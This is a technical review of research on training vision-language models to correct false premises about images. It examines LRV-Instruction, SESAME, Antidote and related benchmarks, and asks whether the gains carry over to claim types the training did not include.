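# Whether training vision-language models to correct false premises carries over to untrained types of claim

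## What premise correction is, and what would count as transfer

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Questions to such a model often contain a claim about the image, and sometimes the claim is wrong. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case with LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model. The model correctly answers that there is no cat in the image when a user asks whether there is one, but it names a colour when the user asks what colour the cat is. The paper also introduces MAD-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with 1,000 misleading questions.

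LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but newer ones fail in the same way. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 258 photographs, and ran five of them again in a mode where the model reasons at length before it answers. For each photograph they chose an object that is there, such as a newspaper, and a similar one that is not, such as a magazine. Over all runs, the models were right 77.8% of the time when asked whether the absent object was in the image, and 43.5% of the time when the question assumed it was there and asked where. The cat case is milder, since the picture doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a cat. With ordinary absent objects, accuracy on the "where" questions was 72.8%.

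Perception errors explain only part of this. In the reasoning runs, more than two thirds of the errors on the look-alike "where" questions were on items where the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the picture contains no licence plate and that it had to answer anyway, then placed the plate to the right of the street sign.

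### False premises and answers that correct them

A false premise is an assumption in a question or statement that the image contradicts. If an image shows no cat, "What colour is the cat?" has a false premise, but "Is there a cat?" does not, because it doesn't assume that there is one.

The term is older than today's models. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) used it in *Question Relevance in VQA* (visual question answering) for questions that do not apply to the accompanying picture. Systems at the time chose from a fixed list of answers, so they answered every question, however odd. Ray and colleagues built a detector that labelled questions as applicable or not, and left identifying the false premise to later work.

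Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017) took up that problem in *The Promise of Premise* and introduced the idea of a premise as a separate, checkable unit. They define premises as facts that a question's wording implies. For example, "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that the man is holding it. They sort premises into objects, attributes and relations, and count a question as relevant to an image only if every premise holds. When a question asks for the colour of the bird in a picture of a dog, they propose answering "There is no bird in the image".

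That answer is a premise correction because it says that the premise is wrong. An answer also counts if it replaces the premise with what the image shows, without saying that the premise is wrong. For example, Qian and colleagues accept "the laptop on the couch" in reply to a question about a laptop under the couch.

Instead of correcting a false premise, a model can answer as if it were true, which *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls cooperation. For example, a user refers to a train as a bus, and the model answers the question about the "bus" without comment. The paper does not treat cooperation as an error in itself, because people do the same in conversation when a slip does not matter. It also does not equate cooperation with sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user against the evidence, because the model may have missed the mismatch.

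Some answers only partly correct the false premise. Wang and colleagues found that Seed-2.0-Lite often said the object was absent and then gave the position of a visible substitute. Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the look-alike "where" questions fell from 68.6% to 54.3% when they changed the model that graded the answers. Small score differences between papers that use different graders are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

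The claim type is what the false claim is about. All the examples below except the cat are slightly shortened from MAD-Bench's grading instructions and sample questions.

| Claim type | Question with a false premise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | What colour is the cat? | No cat |
| Count | What are the three girls doing on their phones? | Two girls |
| Attribute | What is the man doing on the black horse? | A chestnut horse |
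| Spatial or other relation | What colour is the laptop under the couch? | A laptop on the couch |
| Text in the image | What recipes are in the cookbook? | A book about technology projects, as its cover states |

These categories can overlap. The third picture contains a horse but no black horse, so one could describe the error as an absent object. Qian and colleagues separate count errors from existence errors by requiring that the true number differ from the stated one and not be zero. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer division of thirteen subtypes, including the meaning of symbols and the emotional state of people in the picture.

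Models correct some types of false premise much more readily than others, even without special training. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models and found that they corrected a wrong identity (such as a train called a bus) about 56% of the time, a wrong attribute 41% and a wrong location 15%. The gap between identity and attribute did not hold when different words were substituted, but location stayed clearly lowest. Mahendru and colleagues found a similar unevenness in 2017. The best overall detector in their tests scored 76.7% on object premises and 56.0% on attribute premises, where guessing gives 50%.

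### How the training works

Each training example consists of an image, a question with a true or false premise, and a target answer. Li and colleagues generate these examples automatically. A vision-language model looks for a premise of a given type in the image and writes a short caption that contains it. A language model then replaces the premise with a false one and writes a question that mentions the false premise while asking about something else. Without the replacement, the question has a true premise. The target answer to a false-premise question points out the error.

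In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate these target answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a second, worse answer to each question. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, build such pairs from small edits to image descriptions. Suppose a car has a chrome bumper. If the question is about a car with a yellow bumper, the preferred answer begins with "No" and mentions the chrome one, and the rejected answer begins with "Yes". If the question is about the chrome bumper, the preferred answer is "Yes". For an image $x$, a question $q$, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$, the model's preference is

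$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x,q) - \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid x,q)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

over the data. Here $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.1 in their case. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer by a wider margin than the reference model does.

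Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of fixed answers. Li and colleagues first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer receives a reward for its format, conclusion and quality of reasoning. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

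None of these methods determines what the model learns. If all the false questions in training concern absent objects, a model can lower its loss either by checking every claim against the image or by learning when to say that an object is missing. The second would not help it correct a false count. Tests on other types of claim can show which it has learned, if they are designed to distinguish the two.

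### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Take a model whose training consisted of single "what" questions about absent objects. A tester can now depart from the training in several ways.

To test a new claim type, the tester asks what the three girls are doing when there are only two. The form of the question and the setting stay the same, but the false part is now the number of girls.

*A new question form.* The tester keeps the absent cat but asks a yes/no or multiple-choice question. The fall from 77.8% to 43.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from changing the question while keeping the images and absent objects the same. Qian and colleagues wrote their questions with "what", "how" and "where" because strong models resisted false information relatively easily in questions that begin with "is", "are" or "can".

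A test of transfer can put the model in a new situation. Ma and colleagues use conversations of ten turns, in which the user describes an object correctly three times and then repeats one false description for seven turns. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) pair questions with unrelated pictures, so that the whole question is out of place. A tester could also leave out the image. Pushback, where the user disputes the model's answer or repeats a false claim, also counts as a new situation.

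Strictly, only a new claim type tests transfer across claim types. The other changes matter to anyone who wants to use the model, but it could succeed with them even if its skill covers only absent objects. Results are hard to interpret when a test makes several changes at once. If the model above does badly on yes/no questions about spatial relations, it may never have learned to check relations, or it may have trouble with the yes/no format. If it does well, it may only have become more likely to say "no".

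### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares the same model before and after training. Comparing different models is unreliable because their starting points are too far apart. On the look-alike "where" questions of Wang and colleagues, the best untuned model scored 74.8% and the worst 1.9%. Comparing claim types within the trained model is also unreliable, because a model that corrects more false identities than false locations after training probably did so before.

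The test also needs at least one held-out type, a claim type that is absent from the training data. This can be hard to arrange because a question written to test object existence can easily include a claim about colour or position, so the model is trained on those types as well. When training and test questions cover the same types, a gain shows that the training works, but it is not evidence of transfer.

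Then there must be true-premise controls, that is, questions of the same kind whose premises hold. Without them a tester cannot tell correction from over-correction, which is rejecting a premise that is true or declining a question that the image answers. The rate is

$$\text{over-correction rate} = \frac{\text{true-premise questions that the model rejects or declines}}{\text{all true-premise questions}}$$

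Before special training, the 20 models in Ma and colleagues' study wrongly corrected only about 1% of the accurate descriptions at the start of each conversation. Training can raise this rate, so a low rate beforehand doesn't guarantee a low rate afterward.

The extreme case is a model that always says "no". On 100 yes/no questions with a false claim and 100 matching ones with a true claim, it would score perfectly on the false claims but get every true one wrong. It can even score well overall if most of the questions have false premises. In the data Ray and colleagues collected, 79% of the question-image pairs had false premises, so a detector that rejected everything would have been right 79% of the time. They therefore averaged the accuracy on true and false premises, which gives such a detector 50%.

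Paired accuracy is stricter. Each false-premise question has a true-premise partner, and the model scores only if it answers both correctly:

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{+}\,c_i^{-}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $c_i^{+}$ is 1 if the model answers the true-premise question of pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $c_i^{-}$ is the same for the false-premise question. The model that always says "no" scores zero. Miyai and colleagues used the same idea under the name of dual accuracy. Xiao and colleagues combine it with five answer options per question, so that blind guessing succeeds on one pair in 25, or 4%.

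How the pairs are made also matters. Xiao and colleagues kept the image and edited the question, while Mahendru and colleagues kept the question and looked for a similar image in which exactly one premise fails. When the question is edited, a model might sometimes get both halves of a pair right from the wording alone, because the false version sounds less plausible than the true one. This can't happen when both halves use the same question.

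Including true premises in the training data also helps. When Xiao and colleagues applied SFT with only false-premise questions, the accuracy of InternVL-3.5-8B on RePOPE, a yes/no test of whether objects are present, fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. With both true-premise and false-premise questions, it was 92.2%. However, this mixed training still lowered paired accuracy on questions about several objects from 74.2% to 37.5%. DPO on the same data did not cause this drop.

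The last requirement is a comparison model, with the same starting point and the same amount of training, that did train on the held-out type. It shows how much there was to gain. If a model cannot count the girls in a picture, training on false counts may barely help it, and then the failure of object training to help with counts says very little about transfer. With this comparison in hand one can calculate a transfer ratio. Write $S_B$ for the paired accuracy on claim type $B$. Then

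$$\text{transfer ratio}(A \to B) = \frac{S_B(\text{trained on } A) - S_B(\text{untrained})}{S_B(\text{trained on } B) - S_B(\text{untrained})}$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on false counts before training, 50% after training on absent objects, and 60% if trained on false counts instead. The ratio of the gains is 10/20, or 0.5, so training on absent objects produced half the gain of direct training. A ratio near 1 means that almost all of the gain carried over, and a ratio near 0 means that almost none did. If direct training helped, a negative ratio means that training on one type made the model worse at the other.

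When direct training gains only a point or two, the ratio's denominator is so small that noise can produce almost any value, so the raw gains are a better guide. The ratio also doesn't measure how accurate the model becomes, and a model that achieves half of a small gain can still be wrong most of the time. Few experiments include the directly trained models needed to calculate it, but Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their question types, so readers can calculate the ratio from their data.

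## LRV-Instruction: the gains it reported and what later tests found

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced LRV-Instruction, one of the first large training sets with false claims about images. GPT-4 wrote its instructions and answers, about 400,000 pairs in all. Vision-language models at the time tended to answer "yes" to almost anything, which Liu and colleagues attributed to training data in which every instruction matched the image. They therefore added instructions that did not match. The models they trained improved on tests of counting, position and text as well as on tests of absent objects. These gains would show transfer only to types of false claim that the training data did not contain.

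### Three kinds of false instruction

GPT-4 worked from text alone. For photographs, Liu and colleagues gave it the captions and coordinates of about 21 regions per picture, taken from the Visual Genome dataset. Anything the captions left out therefore counted as absent.

The first kind of false instruction mentions an object that is not in the image. For a photograph of a surfer, GPT-4 wrote a request to zoom in on the red bird sitting on the surfboard. The second kind gives an object in the image a wrong attribute, such as calling a white board pink. The third kind changes names, events, numbers or dates in a caption, which Liu and colleagues call knowledge. For example, one question asks whether a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan shows influenza cases in France. The target answer is usually GPT-4's explanation of why the instruction does not fit the image, but for the chart it is "No"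 followed by the original caption.

The first kind covers more than absent objects. GPT-4 was prompted for "nonexistent objects, nonexistent activities, nonexistent attributes, nonexistent interactions", and its output for the surfer includes a second surfer trying to overtake the first, which is in effect a false count because the picture shows only one. The second kind is also broader than its label. One example makes a false claim about position, suggesting that the surfboard is fully immersed when it is mostly out of the water. Every claim type in this report appears somewhere in LRV-Instruction, so training on it is not training on object existence alone. The three labels do not show how often false counts or positions occur.

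The training data are also noisy. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate to the image and 85% of the answers acceptable.

### Gains on MME

Liu and colleagues trained two openly available models with seven billion parameters, MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl. They started MiniGPT4 from a checkpoint that precedes its usual instruction training, and for mPLUG-Owl they replaced one of the original instruction sets with their own. The "before" and "after" scores therefore compare models trained on different instructions, not the released models before and after further training. Besides adding false claims, the new instructions covered sixteen kinds of task, many more than either model had been trained on before.

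The main test was MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images. Each image has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The score for a subtask adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200. A model that always says "yes" gets 50, and one that guesses at random averages 75. After training on LRV-Instruction, MiniGPT4's total over the ten perception subtasks rose from 616 to 896, and mPLUG-Owl's rose from 967 to 1,299.

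The paper also reports that accuracy on MME questions whose correct answer is "no" rose from 0.54 to 0.68 for MiniGPT4 and from 0.55 to 0.78 for mPLUG-Owl. Liu and colleagues call these questions "negative", a term they also use for the false instructions in LRV-Instruction, which are a separate set. Accuracy on the "yes" questions rose as well, from 0.53 to 0.58 for MiniGPT4 and from 0.62 to 0.69 for mPLUG-Owl, so the models did not improve merely by saying "no" more often.

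The scores for the subtasks closest to the claim types are as follows.

| MME subtask | MiniGPT4, original | MiniGPT4, LRV | mPLUG-Owl, original | mPLUG-Owl, LRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 68.3 | 115.0 | 120.0 | 165.0 |
| Count | 55.0 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 111.7 |
| Position | 43.3 | 68.3 | 50.0 | 86.7 |
| Colour | 75.0 | 96.7 | 55.0 | 165.0 |
| Text in the image | 57.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 110.0 |

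MiniGPT4's gains are hard to interpret. The original model's ten perception scores add up to 582, not the 616 given in the main results, so the size of the total gain is uncertain. On another MME subtask, text translation, its score rose from 0 to 77.5. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50, so the original model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and 77.5 is about what random guessing would score. Some of its improvement elsewhere probably also came from learning to answer in the expected form.

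mPLUG-Owl is more informative because its gains are concentrated in the five subtasks above. On the other five perception subtasks, which include posters, landmarks and artworks, it gained less than 13 points each. The original model scored exactly 50 on count and on position, as a model that always says "yes" would. Such a model can gain 25 points by guessing. The LRV model did better than that on count and far better on colour, but on position it was only about 12 points above coin flipping.

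Of the five MME subtasks, count comes closest to testing a held-out claim type, since none of the three kinds of false instruction is specifically about counting. But the training data did include false counts, as the second surfer example shows, and the altered captions include false numbers. None of the five subtasks therefore tests a claim type that the training left out. MME's questions also ask about claims directly instead of presupposing them, so a higher score is not quite evidence of premise correction.

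### Results by kind of claim

Liu and colleagues also scored their models separately on the three kinds of false instruction. GPT-4 graded each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, using captions and coordinates for questions about photographs and a reference answer for questions about altered knowledge. mPLUG-Owl's score rose from 4.20 to 8.90 on nonexistent elements, from 2.46 to 6.50 on wrong attributes and from 2.57 to 6.25 on altered knowledge. Three human experts who rated a sample of answers also preferred the LRV model. But the model had trained on all three kinds. Liu and colleagues drew the 1,000 test examples at random from the same data, selecting by example rather than by image, so some of the photographs may have appeared in training with other questions. They did not train a model on the first kind only, which a test of transfer would need.

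The same difficulty affects AMBER, a set of yes/no questions that separates existence, attributes and relations. On its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, the LRV model beat the original mPLUG-Owl by 0.81 to 0.29 on existence, 0.70 to 0.34 on attributes and 0.69 to 0.26 on relations. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's strength on attributes and relations to the false attributes and relations in its training data, which is direct training rather than transfer.

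Results on POPE, which asks whether a single object is present, suggest that even the model's skill with absent objects was limited. Accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.86 when the absent objects were random, from 0.57 to 0.73 when they were common in photographs generally, and only from 0.60 to 0.65 when they usually accompany the objects in the picture. The three sets use the same claim type and wording but differ in how plausible the absent object is. A model that checked each claim carefully against the image should lose less of its gain when the object becomes plausible, although weak vision could also explain the smaller gains.

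Another experiment varied the mix of true and false instructions in training and tested the results on yes/no questions from LRV-Instruction. With no false instructions in training, accuracy on false ones was below 0.1. With equal numbers of each, it was at least 0.8, and accuracy on true ones was 0.92. When all the training instructions were false, accuracy on true ones fell to 0.10, so the model had learned to reject nearly everything. Training on twice as many true as false instructions gave 0.95 on true ones, so the even mix is better described as a good compromise than as the best on both measures, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it. The experiment covers only trained claim types, but it shows that the mix strongly affects how readily a model answers "no".

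### LRV-V2 on the FINER questions

Xiao and colleagues included a model called LRV-V2 in their 2026 comparison on FINER, whose multiple-choice questions each combine several details of an image, one of which may be wrong. LRV-V2's paired accuracy was between 4.0% and 6.8% on the eight sets of questions, where guessing gives 4.0%. These results alone might suggest that the gains reported in 2023 disappeared on harder questions.

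That conclusion requires a score from before the training, and Xiao and colleagues do not report one for LRV-V2's base model. The 2023 results don't provide one either, because LRV-V2 has thirteen billion parameters and so is not one of the models tested there. It may have started at 4% or lower. Xiao and colleagues also note that the methods they compare use different base models and different data, and that the strength of the base model strongly affects the scores. On a set of questions about several objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much newer model, gets 69.2% without any special training, while LRV-V2 gets 6.1%.

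It is also hard to tell from the score how LRV-V2 fails. A model would score zero if it answered every true-premise question correctly but accepted every false premise, and about 4% if it couldn't handle five long answer options and picked among them at random. LRV-V2's results look more like random picking, though a mixture of errors could give the same numbers. A score from before training would make this a test of whether the skill carries over to longer questions and a new answer format, but not to an untrained type of claim, because objects, attributes and relations are all in LRV-Instruction.

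### Blank and mismatched images

A better-controlled experiment appeared the same year in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions that reach a model with the wrong image or no usable image. Models often answer these as if they had seen the right image. For example, when untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, it answered that this was in the upper right quadrant. The paper's training method, TIDE, includes examples that pair a blank or wrong image with a target answer that declines the question.

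Each test question appears four times, with its own image, a black image, another image from the same domain, and an image from a different domain. The ten domains include chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames. The tests that compare training sets use 500 questions, which gives 1,500 cases with an invalid image. The main measure is the share of those 1,500 answers that are unsupported. GPT-5.5 judges this from the question, the answer and a caption of the image the model received. An answer is unsupported unless it mentions the problem with the image or, for an unrelated image, describes what the image shows. An answer that asserts the missing subject is present always counts as unsupported.

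This judge is too strict. In a check on 420 answers, it flagged 96% of those that humans considered unsupported, but humans agreed with only 60% of its flags, so the true rates are probably lower than reported. The five configurations in the check ranked in the same order under the human labels.

To test LRV-Instruction, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 of its examples, half of them true and half false. Training ran for 800 steps and used 3,200 examples, less than 1% of the full dataset. The rate of unsupported answers rose from 0.447 to 0.739, an increase of 0.292 (95% interval 0.261 to 0.323). The same amount of training on valid, blank and wrong images lowered the rate to 0.061.

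| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Valid images only | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| Generic refusal | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 |
| LRV-Instruction | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.014 |
| Valid and blank | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
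| Valid and same-domain wrong | 0.309 | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 0.108 |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |

The model in the last row has a low rate, but it also declined 22.2% of the questions whose image was valid. LRV training did not cause this kind of over-correction, and accuracy on valid images rose from 0.490 to 0.540.

The 0.739 rate doesn't show that learning to reject false claims made the model worse at noticing invalid images. Training on only valid images, with no false claims, raised the rate to 0.964, so 0.739 looks like an improvement by comparison. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the valid-only examples come from the same ten domains as the test, while LRV-Instruction has its own images and questions. Training on only the true half of the LRV examples would show what the false half contributes, but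 Ahmed and colleagues did not do this.

Answer style may account for part of the rise. Instructing the untuned model to answer directly was enough to raise its rate from 0.447 to 0.899. The answers in LRV-Instruction are at most 30 words, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has fewer chances to mention that something is wrong with the picture or to describe what it really shows.

The generic-refusal control tests another explanation, that any practice in declining would help. It combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 9,000 in which the image is valid but no still image could answer the question, such as who took the picture or what happened afterwards. The model learns to decline with the same sentence that TIDE uses for wrong images. Its rate of unsupported answers was 0.773, and two more training runs gave rates between 0.773 and 0.807. The model had largely learned to recognise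 the refusal questions, which came from only 36 templates. It answered about 40% of the questions with invalid images on the three document domains, where the test questions resemble those templates, and at least 95% on the other seven domains.

A second judge, which reads only the response and gives no credit for describing the wrong image, scored the untuned model at 0.741 and the generic-refusal model at 0.794. The control made little difference by that measure, so the size of the rise depends heavily on the judge. The LRV model has no published score from the second judge.

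The LRV result comes from a single training run, so the interval from 0.261 to 0.323 reflects the choice of test questions but not chance variation between runs. Rates varied by less than 0.1 across repeated runs of the generic-refusal and TIDE training, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.292. A different model, or more of the LRV data, might still give a different result.

This effect, whatever its size, does not concern transfer between claim types. In LRV-Instruction the image is always valid and the error is in the user's words, whereas the test by Ahmed and colleagues pairs a sound question with the wrong image, as in the mismatched pairs that Miyai and colleagues used. A question about a colon, asked with a black image, could even be seen as an extreme case of an absent object, a claim type that LRV-Instruction covers thoroughly. On that view, the model failed on a trained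 type in a new situation. The test also used X-rays, slides and documents instead of mostly everyday photographs, and this change could have worsened the failure.

The other rows of the table show how closely the learned behaviour can follow the training examples. Training with blank images eliminated unsupported answers on blank images, but the rate of such answers on wrong images was still 0.916. Training with wrong images from the same domain carried over well to images from other domains, where the rate fell to 0.050, but the rate on blank images was still 0.624.

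Ahmed and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, whether learning to decline invalid images helps a model answer questions about valid ones. They used HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, most of which come with a relevant image. Their full method, which adds an earlier stage of training to match questions with images, scored 0.567, against 0.562 for the untuned model. The interval for the difference runs from −0.030 to 0.043, so the training brought no measurable gain.

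## SESAME and Antidote: training centred on absent objects

LRV-Instruction contains every claim type, which leaves none for testing transfer. SESAME and Antidote focus more narrowly on objects that are not in the image. A model trained only on absent objects would suit such a test. SESAME doesn't quite fit, because its training data also include false attributes and relations. Antidote fits much better, but its published tests cover only absent objects, image descriptions and general ability.

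### SESAME: outlining an object that may not be there

*See, Say, and Segment* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2023) studies referring segmentation, a task in which the user describes an object, such as "a man in a green shirt on the left elephant", and the model marks the object's pixels. The marked area is called a mask. LISA, a leading model for this task at the time, drew a mask for practically every request, even when the object was not in the picture. LISA was built on LLaVA, which could often detect that an object was missing, and Wu, Biamby and colleagues think segmentation training made the model lose this ability.

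SESAME starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and learns to first decide whether the requested object is in the image. If it isn't, SESAME tells the user and may suggest what they meant. For example, when a user asks for the purple bus, it answers that there is no purple school bus but there is a yellow one. If the object is there, a second component, Segment Anything, draws the mask.

The false requests come from three related datasets, FP-RefCOCO, FP-RefCOCO+ and FP-RefCOCOg. Wu, Biamby and colleagues took true descriptions of objects in photographs and had a GPT model change one element of each, which could be the object, an adjective or a relation. One version replaced the man on the elephant with an orangutan, and another put him under the elephant. A brown and black bird became yellow and red. The original description serves as the target correction.

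SESAME therefore trains on false attributes and relations. The instructions to the GPT model do not mention counts or text in the image, so claims about these are the closest to held-out types, but the paper does not test either.

Some of the supposedly false descriptions may be true. The GPT model was given the original descriptions but not the photograph, and the cleaning afterwards only ensured that its output was readable. In one example from its instructions, "the vase on the right" becomes "the vase in the back", which could easily describe the same vase.

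About 70% of SESAME's training examples come from the FP-RefCOCO sets, with nine true requests for every false one. Another 20% are ordinary questions about images. The last 10% come from R-RefCOCO, an older dataset whose false requests mostly name random absent objects. The model learns to answer these false requests by denying that the object is there, without suggesting another.

When Wu, Biamby and colleagues trained their model without the older R-RefCOCO data, they asked it for the left bookshelf in a picture with no bookshelf. It answered that there was no left bookshelf but there was a right one. Swapping "left" and "right" is a common way to make a false description, and the model had apparently learned to undo the swap without looking at the image. With R-RefCOCO included, it answered that there was no bookshelf. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can correctly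 reject a false premise and still guess the correction from the wording.

### What the 55% improvement means

According to the paper's abstract, SESAME detects false premises up to 55% better than existing approaches. This is a relative gain over LISA. On FP-RefCOCO, SESAME's accuracy is 79.84% and LISA's is 51.36%, a difference of 28 percentage points. About half the requests in the test have true premises, so LISA scores 51% by accepting everything.

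A better comparison is the system in the middle column below, in which untuned LLaVA-1.5 checks whether the object is present and LISA then draws the mask.

| Measure | LISA | LLaVA-1.5, then LISA | SESAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, FP-RefCOCO | 51.36% | 75.59% | 79.84% |
| Detection accuracy, FP-RefCOCO+ | 51.32% | 75.03% | 80.00% |
| Detection accuracy, FP-RefCOCOg | 51.25% | 76.07% | 81.78% |
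| False requests rejected, FP-RefCOCOg | 0.00% | 58.76% | 67.89% |
| True requests accepted, FP-RefCOCOg | 100.00% | 94.64% | 96.64% |
| Correction score, FP-RefCOCOg | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SESAME is only four to six points more accurate than this system. That system's score is also an imperfect measure of performance before training, because LLaVA received a long prompt with worked examples of how to deny an object and suggest another. SESAME also accepts more of the true requests, so its gain does not come from over-correction. However, SESAME still accepts about a third of the false requests.

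The correction score is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the suggested correction matches a true description of the same object. The abstract's claim that users get helpful feedback "up to 67% of the time" seems to rest on the score of 0.67, which is an average similarity, not a share of helpful answers. Wu, Biamby and colleagues do not report detection or correction separately for changed objects, attributes and relations, so the nine-point gain in rejecting false requests could come mostly from objects.

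All these tests use new images but the same form of request and the same kinds of false claim as the training. This is also true of a further test with indirect requests, such as "the place where piano players should sit", because Wu, Biamby and colleagues trained a version of SESAME for it on indirect requests too, including false ones. This version rejected 86.5% of the false requests and 10% of the true ones, while LLaVA followed by LISA rejected 7.0% of the false requests and 0.5% of the true ones. So here the training did cause some over-correction.

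### Later tests of SESAME

Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, tested SESAME on edited photographs. They used an image generator to replace one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. They then asked the model to segment the elephant in the edited picture and the giraffe in the original. It should draw nothing in either case.

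Their score measures how much the model draws anyway. If $M$ is the area of the object that is really there, $C$ the part of the mask that falls on it, and $N$ the part that falls elsewhere, the score is

$$\text{CMS} = \frac{\alpha|C| + |N|}{\alpha|M|}$$

with $\alpha = 3$, so drawing on the similar object costs more than drawing elsewhere. An empty mask scores 0, and a mask that exactly covers the wrong object scores 1.

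For direct descriptions of objects, SESAME scored 0.20 on the original pictures and 0.43 on the edited ones, while LISA-7B scored 0.31 and 0.73. SESAME's proportional advantage was thus at least as large on the edited pictures as on the originals. RobustSeg, which Li, Juvekar and colleagues trained on edited pairs as well as on FP-RefCOCO, scored 0.40 on the edited pictures, only slightly better than SESAME.

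This is good evidence that SESAME's training carries over to new images. However, Li, Juvekar and colleagues found that SESAME sometimes suppresses the mask when the object is present, and a model that produces fewer masks will score better on absent objects even if it is no better at detecting whether an object is there. The false claims in this test still concern which object is in the picture, so it does not cover a new type of claim.

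Two newer models, RobustSeg and READ (from *Reasoning to Attend*, 2024), beat SESAME by 2.4 to 3.5 points of overall accuracy on the FP-RefCOCO sets. These scores combine changed objects, attributes and relations, so they do not show which kind of change the newer models handle better.

*FineCops-Ref* (2024) would be a more useful test for this purpose because it sorts false descriptions by what is wrong with them. The models it tested were fairly good at recognising that an object was absent but poor at relations. They also did worse when two attributes in a description were swapped than when one was replaced. There appears to be no published result for SESAME on this test, and even a good result on attributes and relations would reflect direct training rather than carry-over. A test of SESAME on false counts or misread text would be more informative, but none seems to exist.

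*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists in newer segmentation models. The researchers edit an object's surface, material or surroundings, then ask the model to segment something the object now resembles. SAM3, a recent version of Segment Anything that accepts text, confidently outlined a teddy bear in a snowy scene when asked for a polar bear. The edits make the object's attributes or surroundings misleading, but the false claim is still about what the object is.

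### Antidote: synthetic pictures with something missing

*Antidote* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to ordinary questions and answers. The researchers noticed that even a model trained to avoid hallucination failed as in the cat example, denying that there was a car but then naming its brand. They call false-premise questions about absent objects "counterfactual presupposition questions".

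Antidote attributes mistakes about absent objects to models' expectation that certain objects appear together. It therefore uses generated pictures in which a usual object is missing. One example begins with a caption about a speedboat on open water near a city. DeepSeek-V2, a language model, lists the objects in the caption, then others that often appear in such scenes, such as a bridge, a seagull and an island. Stable Diffusion 3 generates a picture from the caption, with instructions to leave out the second group. An object detector checks the picture, and any object that is wrongly present or missing is removed from its list. DeepSeek-V2 then writes one question about an absent object ("What is the bridge made of in the background?") and another about an object that is there. About 10,000 of 14,000 scenes passed the check.

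The model being trained generates both answers in each preference pair. It first answers the question normally, then answers again with a hint stating the relevant fact, for instance that there is no bridge. The second answer becomes the preferred one and the first the rejected one. DPO training then shows the model the question without the hint, so it has to learn to give the preferred answer from the picture. Wu, Zhang and colleagues discard pairs whose answers are nearly the same, because the model would learn little from them.

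The final training set has 20,000 examples:

- 5,000 questions with a false premise
- 5,000 questions with a true premise
- 2,000 direct questions about whether an object is present
- 8,000 requests to describe the picture

This is the narrowest training set considered so far, because every false premise in it concerns an absent object. The instructions for writing the questions, in the supplement to *Antidote*, even discourage questions that begin with "where" or "how many".

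The descriptions are a partial exception because their hint includes the whole caption, so the preferred description may also correct a wrong attribute or relation. This gives the model some practice in describing attributes and relations accurately, but not in rejecting a user's false claims about them.

### Results on CP-Bench

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also built CP-Bench, which has a development set of generated pictures and a test set of real photographs. Each set has 1,000 questions, half with a false premise and half with a true one. The questions about photographs are divided into item, knowledge, scene and activity, but these categories are not types of claim. An item question asks about the tag on a bottle of milk that isn't there, a scene question about an absent toilet, and an activity question about an absent driver. The closest example to a question about text in the image asks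 about a player's number when the uniform has none, but it also assumes that something absent exists.

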